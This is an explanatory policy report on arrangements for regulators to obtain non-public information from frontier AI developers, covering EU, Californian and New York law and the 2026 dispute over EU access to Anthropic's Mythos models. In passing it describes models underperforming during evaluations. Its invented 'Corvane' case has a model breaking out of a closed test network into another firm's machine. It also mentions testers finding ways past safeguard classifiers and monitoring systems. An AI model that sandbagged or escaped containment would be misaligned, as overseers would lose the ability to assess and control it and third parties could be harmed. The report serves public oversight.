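# Non-public information access arrangements between AI developers and regulators

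## What regulators need to know and how they can find it out

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do and what goes wrong with them, but they publish only part of it. A government that wants to regulate the models needs an arrangement for getting the rest. The arrangement may be only a company's promise to keep officials informed, or it may be a law with penalties. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on such access. Their regulators include the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of safety incidents.

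### What developers know and regulators do not

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" for cases where one party to a transaction knows relevant facts that the other does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to AI developers, who know what data they trained their models on, what safety problems arose during development and how the models performed on internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company. Developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding it, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but they can also use secrecy to hide bad practices, such as training on unlicensed material. Training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot rebuild one to see how it works.

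The lack of information extends well beyond training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, also found too little information about safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release.

Regulators' information gap is widest for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can learn about a model on the market without its developer's cooperation, through user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' comparisons with their own models. These sources are missing for a model that only employees use. Such a model may also be riskier, since companies often run internal versions without the training that makes a public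 model refuse harmful requests, and may let them change code or launch training runs.

### Which decisions the facts serve

The results of tests for dangerous capabilities help regulators make their largest decision, whether to let development or release go ahead. *The Closing Window (2026)* argues that governments have to know when to step in before catastrophically dangerous systems exist, and that without mandatory reporting a company could train and release such a model before officials knew it existed. The same results inform smaller decisions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how national security experts could propose further tests after a report that a model has new cyber or biological capabilities. Regulators need to know how the developer ran the tests as well as the scores, because models sometimes underperform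 when they are being evaluated and many benchmarks measure their subject badly.

Facts about training help a government to prepare. Until recently officials learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* recalls. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, goes through what a developer could disclose beforehand and what each item is good for:

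- The start and end dates of training let government testers keep staff free for the finished model.
- The expected amount of computation shows whether the model will cross a legal threshold for extra scrutiny.
- A description of the data shows, for example, whether the model will learn from biological sequences, which bears on its possible use in weapons.
- The location and ownership of the computing cluster tell officials who is responsible for the run and what they may have to protect.

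Belfield adds that regulators can check some of these items against one another. Duration, computation, quantity of data and expected capability should be roughly proportional, so a regulator can ask about any figure that is out of line.

Security information helps regulators decide whether the state should help a developer protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since the developer may be unable to defend them against a foreign intelligence service without that help. Information about safeguards helps regulators judge whether a model is protected well enough to release. Sharing it can also lead to better safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters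 that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen them.

Incident reports show where precautions failed, and the lessons may apply to every developer with a similar set-up. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

For internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues want to know which tasks the models do, how long they run without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers indicate how far an accident could spread, since a compromised model that writes training data for its successor could poison the successor too. Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers report how much of their internal computing goes to such models, as a sign of how quickly AI research is becoming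 automated.

All of these lists are proposals by researchers, some of whom, in the case of Kolt and colleagues, worked at Google DeepMind. The lists are based on arguments about what information officials could use, rather than on evidence of what they have used. Kolt and colleagues warn that recipients may lack the capacity to analyse the information.

### Four arrangements

An undertaking is a developer's promise, here to give information to a government. It is legally binding only if a contract, a statute or an official decision makes it so. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The Trump administration's accord with six companies is also an undertaking, and is described as nonbinding in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force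 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

An on-request duty is a legal duty to give a regulator information when it asks. The regulator sends a request for information, a formal written demand that states its legal basis, what is wanted and the deadline. The EU AI Act provides for such requests. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights on request.

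A standing report is information that a developer must send to a regulator on a schedule or after a set event, without being asked. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to send a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both laws also require reports of critical safety incidents.

Public disclosure is information that a developer publishes, whether voluntarily or because it must. SB 53 requires some disclosures, including the safety framework, a document explaining how the developer identifies severe risks, tests for them and responds.

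| Arrangement | Who starts the exchange | Who chooses the content | Who sees it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertaking | The developer, or an official who asks informally | The developer | The officials whom the developer picks | Lost goodwill and bad press; no legal penalty unless something else makes the promise binding |
| On-request duty | The regulator | The regulator, within the limits of the statute | The regulator, and any body with which the law lets it share | The penalty or order that the statute provides |
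| Standing report | The calendar or a set event | The legislature or regulator in advance; the developer writes the text | The regulator, and any body with which the law lets it share | The penalty for a missing, late or false report |
| Public disclosure | The developer, or a legal trigger such as a release | The developer, within any legal minimum | Everyone, competitors and attackers included | Criticism if publication is voluntary; a penalty if the law requires it |

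Audits and model access can accompany any of the four. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's records, practices or models against stated criteria. Model access is the ability to test a model directly, and it ranges from ordinary queries to inspection of the weights and code. Either may rest on a developer's promise. Anthropic let David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spend three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring its own AI agents, and Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses. Under the White House accord, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a statute required such audits or access, a developer could not cancel them.

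In practice, regulatory regimes combine these arrangements. California's SB 53 includes published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and whistleblower protections, according to the bill's digest (California Legislature, 2025). New York adds a register by requiring large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there.

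In the EU, much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before placing a model on the market, signatories send the AI Office a model report describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also keep detailed records for at least ten years and in some cases publish summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Keeping records matters when developers must provide information on request, because a regulator can only obtain records that still exist.

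### An invented example

The company and dates here are invented, but the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, made enquiries about real cases of this kind in 2026.

Corvane, a frontier developer, is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The test runs on a closed network. On 3 March the model finds a badly configured server, uses it to reach the internet and reads files on an unrelated firm's machine. An engineer notices the traffic in the logs on 5 March and stops the test. Nobody outside Corvane knows. The company's staff use the same model every day to write training code, and Corvane plans to release it in September.

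Corvane has undertaken to tell the government about important safety findings where appropriate. The head of safety wants to telephone the regulator that afternoon, but the lawyers worry that the unrelated firm could sue. Corvane would break no law either way. If the head of safety wins the argument, the regulator will hear on 5 March, sooner than any of the statutory deadlines below would require. Otherwise, it may hear in September or never.

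Under an on-request duty, the regulator could demand the logs, the design of the test and the internal messages about it, but on 5 March it has no reason to. It would learn of the escape that month only if Corvane had already received a request that covered it, such as a February letter asking for every failure of containment over the next six months, and only if the statute allows requests about future events. Otherwise the regulator has to wait until another source alerts it. Suppose an employee writes to it in June. The regulator sends a request the same week and gets far more detail than a short notice in March would have given, but by then the model has been writing training code for another three months.

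Where the law requires standing reports, what the regulator learns and when depends on whether the escape meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. If it does, and the clock starts when the engineer finds the traffic, New York's 72-hour limit, as Kwon and Casper recorded it in January 2026, would require a report by 8 March. The EU Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would end on 10 March, and California's ordinary 15-day limit on 20 March. If the escape doesn't meet the definition, it might appear in the next quarterly summary, perhaps as one sentence. Both state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data, so Corvane would decide how to word that sentence.

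Public disclosure alone would probably leave the regulator waiting until September. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to a third party, but not when it only uses the model internally. Corvane would have good reason to leave out how the model escaped, because competitors and hackers will read the report. If the company drops the model in July, it will not have to publish a report at all.

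In the example, standing reports inform the regulator sooner, while an on-request duty gives it more detail. The two can be used together, since a five-line notice on 8 March gives the regulator grounds to send a detailed request on 9 March. But this depends on the reporting definition happening to cover the event. If the model tried to get out and failed, the definition might well not cover it, and the regulator would again have to ask.

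### Where the positions divide

Supporters of the different arrangements disagree mainly over four questions. One is whether a regulator can know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, because officials need to know that a powerful internal system exists before they can use their powers to find out about it. Officials can use a register like New York's to find out which companies to write to, but not which systems those companies run.

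It also matters whether anyone can check developers' answers, which may be inaccurate by accident or on purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions. The objection applies at least as strongly to an undertaking.

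A developer will share more if it trusts the regulator to keep the material from competitors and thieves. Confidentiality also matters because some of the material, such as a description of how to get past a safeguard, is dangerous. But if a regulator receives everything in private, the public cannot judge it or tell whether it acted on a warning.

Without penalties for developers that refuse or mislead regulators, a legal duty to share information may be little stronger than a promise. But a company that must hand over its test results, and may face liability for what they show, has a reason to test less thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues raise this risk and suggest protecting developers from liability for what they report, while punishing those that report falsely.

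## Relying on developers' promises to inform governments

Supporters of voluntary sharing would let developers decide what to tell a government and when, at least for anything short of a serious incident. They think officials would learn more this way than under a legal duty to disclose, because a company that fears punishment for its test results will share less.

### The case for voluntary sharing

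The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the industry's version of the argument. The Forum is a trade body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It distinguishes incident reporting, where a company formally notifies an authority of an event that meets a set definition, from information sharing, a continuing exchange from which both sides learn. The Forum accepts that a law may require incident reports, but it does not want legal duties applied to information sharing, which it calls "heavily trust-dependent".

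The Forum's main reason is candour. It expects that if telling officials something can trigger a formal reporting duty, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". For example, if a company had to file a formal report because its safety team mentioned a worrying test result at a meeting with officials, its lawyers would review what the team planned to say at the next one.

A developer can also voluntarily brief an agency on early findings before knowing what caused them, whereas a statutory report may have to include an explanation that nobody has yet. The Forum warns that tight statutory deadlines produce "premature and unreliable reports".

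A model's developers are likely to be the first to see it behave oddly. Many such events fit no legal definition, and the Forum thinks voluntary reporting suits near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reporting. It argues that if a law required companies to report all of them, the serious reports could get lost among the trivial ones.

A company that chooses who receives its information can explain a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, to only the few people who need to know how it works. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share such details with one another. The agreement covers model weaknesses, threats such as attempted model theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. Companies can also change such an agreement as soon as they all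 consent, while tests written into a statute might be out of date within a year.

The Trump administration has taken a similar approach. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaunched the US government's AI testing institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers.

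The candour argument is plausible, but the Forum has little evidence that it applies to governments. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how members use the agreement. The scheme does not yet include a government, and the Forum says only that it is working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Frankness among the Forum's members is weak evidence of how frank they would be with officials, because companies that face the same attackers gain by warning one another, while a company that warns a regulator risks delaying its own release.

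### What companies have promised, and to whom

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to work toward sharing information with governments and each other about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. The document set no threshold or deadline for informing the government.

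Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, developers should share unpublished information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Each developer decides which actors to trust and what is appropriate. The only governments the clause mentions are home governments, so it gives the European Commission no particular claim to an American developer's information.

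Companies then wrote safety frameworks to carry out the Seoul commitments, and many of these frameworks left them the same latitude. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reported from the Paris AI summit that Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, objected to clauses saying that a company "may decide" or "aims" to share information with governments, and wanted the commitments written into legislation. Sara Hooker of Cohere, which had signed the Seoul commitments, also questioned whether voluntary commitments would be actionable in the long term. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, was more sympathetic. He saw them as a possible step towards legislation, but one that added to what developers already had to deal with.

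In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute searched the companies' own documents for promises to notify governments. It found one with a definite trigger at Anthropic, which said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, the second level on Anthropic's scale of safeguards. Google DeepMind made a looser promise. If the company judges that a model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share" relevant information with the authorities where it thinks this will make frontier AI safer. The Future of Life Institute found no such promise at OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

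Agreements with government testing institutes go further, because officials can examine the model themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also provide early access, according to Reporter.gr's *ΕΕ*. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government has published general memoranda with the two companies, but such memoranda let the company decide whether the institute sees its next model.

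The White House accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, mainly covers controls inside the companies. How much officials learn from it will depend on what the external auditors are allowed to tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

| Promise | Information covered | Who decides | Is the text public? |
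|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards | The company | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Details of implementation too sensitive to publish | The company | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework, late 2025 | The fact that a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | The company, by its own assessment | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework, late 2025 | Relevant information about a model that poses an unmitigated, material risk | The company, by its own assessment | Yes |
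| Agreements with the US institute | Early access to models for testing | The company and the institute together | The government announced the 2024 agreements without publishing the full text |
| Arrangements with the UK institute | Access to some models for testing | The company and the institute together | General memoranda only |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls and external audit | The company, within the accord's terms | The White House released the accord, according to Forbes |

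*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies commit to in their safety frameworks. The study, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers support each score with quotations and their reasoning.

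Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores cover each framework as a whole, and sharing information with governments is a small part of that. The median for governance, which includes independent oversight and openness to outsiders, was 20%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so much higher scores were possible with commitments that developers had already made.

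Vague wording is a large part of the problem. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Officials cannot tell from such wording when a company will inform them, or show afterwards that it should have done so. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

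The study acknowledges as a limitation that a company's written commitments may not match what it does. A developer with a vague framework may still brief officials every week. The events of 2026 showed how far companies' conduct can differ from their written commitments.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to a small group of mainly American companies, rather than the public, through an initiative called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers exploited them. The British institute tested the model directly, but no EU body could.

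The European Commission confirmed on 17 April that it was in talks with Anthropic. The Star's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that Anthropic had committed to the EU's Code of Practice. He said the code obliged signatories to assess and mitigate risks even from services they might not offer in Europe. By early May Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, whose remarks Reporter.gr relayed. Finance ministers wanted more information because they feared that attackers could use such a model against European banks.

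OpenAI then offered the EU access to its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, without being asked. StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) va oferi UE acces la noul model GPT-5.5-Cyber* lists companies, governments, cybersecurity institutions and the AI Office among the intended users. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said AI labs should not be the only ones to decide cybersecurity standards. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Regnier contrasted the two companies at a press briefing. He said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had produced good exchanges but nothing that allowed him to speculate about access.

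Accounts differ on how hard the Commission had pressed for access to Mythos. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports Regnier as saying that the Commission had tried for weeks to gain access. But The Decoder noted that he avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reported that the meetings had included no direct talks on access for European entities.

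Relations were tense by then. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because the invitation came "at short notice". Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. An ENISA spokesperson said in The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* that "the conditions are still being agreed", and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access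 to its Mythos model* reported that the European side still had to arrange a secure way to use it.

On 12 June, before the two sides had settled the terms, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placing the newer models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the controls would block access by foreign governments, companies and individuals. Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that the US government suspected a jailbreak could bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic disputed this and said it had consulted several governments about the models' security before release. The Commission replied that emergency measures must not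 discriminate against partners.

ENISA and Anthropic were still due to meet on 18 June, and the talks had turned to whether any form of access could satisfy the US directive. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Washington first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, then lifted the directive on 30 June. The next day the Commission said the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

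After another ten weeks, on 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that by then the agency had received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

### Reluctance and legal obstacles

The US export order legally barred access for less than three weeks of these five months, from 12 to 30 June. The delays before and after it need separate explanations, and a contrast between one helpful company and one unhelpful one doesn't fully explain what happened.

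As far as press reports show, the American objections were informal before 12 June. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House opposed extending Mythos to about 70 more companies because of security concerns and a shortage of computing capacity. Quartz relayed a Bloomberg report that Washington had blocked at least some of Anthropic's attempts to widen the programme, and a CNBC report that Anthropic believed it needed American clearance before giving foreign governments access. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, also citing Bloomberg, says the company was eager to add organisations but the US government was holding it back. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, so the company had good reason to take even an informal objection seriously.

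Still, Washington's objections cannot fully explain how Anthropic treated EU officials. The British institute tested Mythos while the Commission was waiting, so Anthropic could give at least one foreign government access. Anthropic could also have discussed the model's risks with members of the European Parliament without handing it over. Short notice may well explain why the company refused, but a company keen to inform officials would presumably have proposed another date.

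The delay after 30 June is the hardest to explain. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, describes months of dispute over the type and scope of ENISA's access and says that foreign institutions' position remained unresolved after Washington eased its restrictions. Anthropic declined to comment. The AI Office's powers began in August and access followed in September, a sequence equally consistent with Regnier's warning having worked and with a slow negotiation over security.

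OpenAI's conduct shows that a willing developer could offer access in May, and its model was not obviously weaker. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the British institute's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos 68.6%, according to Raconteur. Comparing the two companies' conduct slightly favors OpenAI, though, because the June order named only Anthropic's models and OpenAI had a reason to please Brussels. The Commission was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category with heavier duties under EU law. A regulator that relies on this kind of goodwill may get less of it once the company's interests change.

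The written promises were a poor guide to who would share first. Anthropic had the highest score in the SaferAI study and the clearest notification clause, while the Future of Life Institute had found no such clause at OpenAI. It is also unclear whether Anthropic broke any promise by making the Commission wait, because its clause named the US government and the Seoul text let the company choose the "trusted actors". I think this gap in the promises matters more than Anthropic's motives, which outsiders can only guess at. A foreign regulator that relies on promises needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's home government. A European legal duty could have dealt with any reluctance by Anthropic, but during the export ban it would have left the company with conflicting orders from two governments.

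The EU also obtained less than it had wanted in September. ENISA, which does not supervise AI developers (that is the AI Office's job), did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version. The British institute did not get it either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Business Standard, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original. An EU official told AFP that the same difficulty could arise again, in a report The New Indian Express carried in October. By then, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about that summer's security incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

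## A legal duty to hand over information on request

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop these models and place them on the European market. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which is why it could put formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers must also write certain records in advance so that officials can request them. Developers can no longer decide alone what regulators learn, as they could when regulators relied on promises, but they do not have to report constantly or publish everything they know.

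### The case for reading records only when there is a reason

In data protection, the EU has already tried requiring organisations to report without being asked. A 1995 directive generally required them to notify a regulator when they processed personal data. The EU abolished that duty when it adopted the GDPR, its current data protection law, in 2016. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the notifications had created administrative and financial burdens without always improving the protection of personal data. Many organisations now have to keep a record of how they use personal data and show it to the regulator on request.

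The precedent only partly fits frontier AI. Data protection regulators oversee millions of organisations, whereas the AI Office deals with a few dozen model providers. A provider that has already written its documentation would spend little more by sending it in, so a duty to provide it only on request mainly saves the regulator's resources. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If providers had to file everything, those staff would have to read, store and guard every document and revision, and a single leak from the office could expose many developers' secrets.

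Officials can also use a request to get facts that nobody thought to include on a reporting form. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, few lawmakers would have thought to ask how a company's test agents had broken into another company's servers, but an official with a general power to request information can ask that a week after such a break-in.

A legal duty also stops developers such as Anthropic from choosing who receives the information, which the Seoul commitments had let them do. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative within it.

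The Frontier Model Forum objected that legal duties make companies guarded. An on-request duty leaves some room for the informal exchange that the Forum values, because officials can talk to a company first and send a formal letter only if the talks fail. The European Commission's guidance page for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls such talks "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough. The Forum's worry still has some force, since employees who expect a regulator to read their records may write less in them. Lawmakers cannot fully solve this by setting minimum contents for a document, because they cannot make an engineer write the frank internal message that would tell officials most.

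The Act's rules on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so the year in between gives some evidence of what enforcement power adds to the duty. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies were hesitant even about the summary of training data, which the Act requires providers to publish. Some may have had a legal excuse, since the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. One official's impression is thin evidence, but it suggests that large companies may treat a duty that nobody can enforce much like a voluntary commitment.

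### What providers must write down

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to draw up technical documentation for each general-purpose model and keep it up to date, so that they can give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. An annex lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, its architecture and its number of parameters
- the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them
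- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it
- the computing power and time that training took, and its known or estimated energy use

For a model with systemic risk, the provider adds a detailed account of how it evaluated the model, what it found and any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

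The Code of Practice turns this list into a template, the Model Documentation Form. Some entries are quite exact, such as the total number of parameters, which signatories record to at least two significant figures. The form also marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products. Signatories make the downstream items available without waiting for a request, but the AI Office must request its items. Its request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. National authorities request their items through the AI Office.

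Signatories promise to publish contact details for such requests and to answer with the latest version of the information by the deadline in the letter. They also keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release and protect them from unintended changes.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form. Both companies still have to keep the documentation that Article 53 requires, and the Commission has the same power to ask them for it.

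The form is better suited to describing a finished model than to recording events. An official who reads it will learn how much computing power the provider used, but not whether an agent escaped during a test. The Code's safety chapter adds records of evaluations and safeguards for models with systemic risk, and signatories send part of that material to the AI Office in model reports. The regulator would still have to ask separately for most details of an incident. In the invented case of Corvane, whose unreleased model broke out of a test, the company might not have completed the form at all, because signatories need to have it ready only when they place the model on the market.

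### From dialogue to formal request

The European Commission's *Article 91* gives the text of the power as it stood on 27 July 2026, after amendments to other parts of the Act. The Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it keeps under Article 53 and Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. It may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This second category is far wider and could include network logs, internal messages and the design of a test. Officials do not need to suspect a breach, but they must be able to connect their question to a duty in the Act.

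Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 91 sets no timetable or agenda for it. Officials can use the talks to find out which documents exist and what the company calls them. The company can point out that a question is ambiguous or would take months to answer.

If the AI Office goes ahead, the request must contain five things:

- **The legal basis.** The provider can see from this that the letter is a formal demand, and under which power the Commission sent it.
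- **The purpose.** This gives the provider a way to judge whether the information is really necessary, and grounds to object if it is not.
- **The information required.** The Commission has to specify it, so a demand for everything the company knows about safety would probably fail.
- **The deadline.** The Act has no standard period, so the Commission sets one each time.
- **The fines for a bad answer.** The letter must mention the penalties for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

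Officials might cite Article 91 in a request to Corvane and state that they want to assess the company's cybersecurity under Article 55. They could demand, within three weeks, the network logs for 3 to 5 March, the design of the test and all messages about the escape. If they asked only for "information on recent security incidents", Corvane's lawyers would have more room to decide what counted as an incident.

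The provider or its representative must supply the information. For a company, this duty falls on whoever the law or its statutes authorise to represent it, usually senior managers. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if their answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The engineer who noticed Corvane's escape in the logs therefore need not be involved in the reply. The rule makes it clear whom to blame for a false answer, but it probably also makes answers more cautious than those technical staff would give each other by telephone.

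A scientific panel of outside experts, which the Act created to advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request. The panel has up to 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists requesting information among the panel's powers, but the panel must go through the Commission by sending it a "duly substantiated" request. The Commission may decline, or it may question the provider if the panel needs the information for its tasks and the demand is proportionate. The panel can separately send the AI Office a formal alert about a possible systemic risk, which could lead officials to request information on their own initiative.

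The first letters caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the amended AI Act has the same two types of request, but only for certain AI systems under Article 75, such as those a provider builds on its own model.

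Article 91 makes no such distinction. Under its fifth paragraph the provider "shall supply the information requested", so a company must answer any request about its model made under that article, whatever the letter is called. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine. But Article 91 does not require a second request, and Righini told The Next Web that refusing a request was enough for a fine.

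### The first requests

The Commission first used the power in August 2026, about three weeks after it took effect. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, while the Mondaq article dates them to 29 August. Euractiv reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had made the requests that week, which is consistent with Monday 24 August and rules out the later date. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published the following weekend.

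In her interview with Euractiv, Virkkunen said officials asked the most advanced developers how they protect their models, both on computer networks and in buildings, from theft by humans or an AI. Officials also asked how much access the companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. On 9 October she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

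Other questions concerned copyright. The Commission sent these in formal letters to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal enquiries about copyright.

Reports conflict on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and the Mondaq article both say that more than 30 companies received copyright questions, and they count the safety requests separately. But Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the same day that a Commission spokesman gave that figure for companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that received requests on safety, security and training. The news agency AFP, in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), also attributed the figure to the Commission, but as the overall number.

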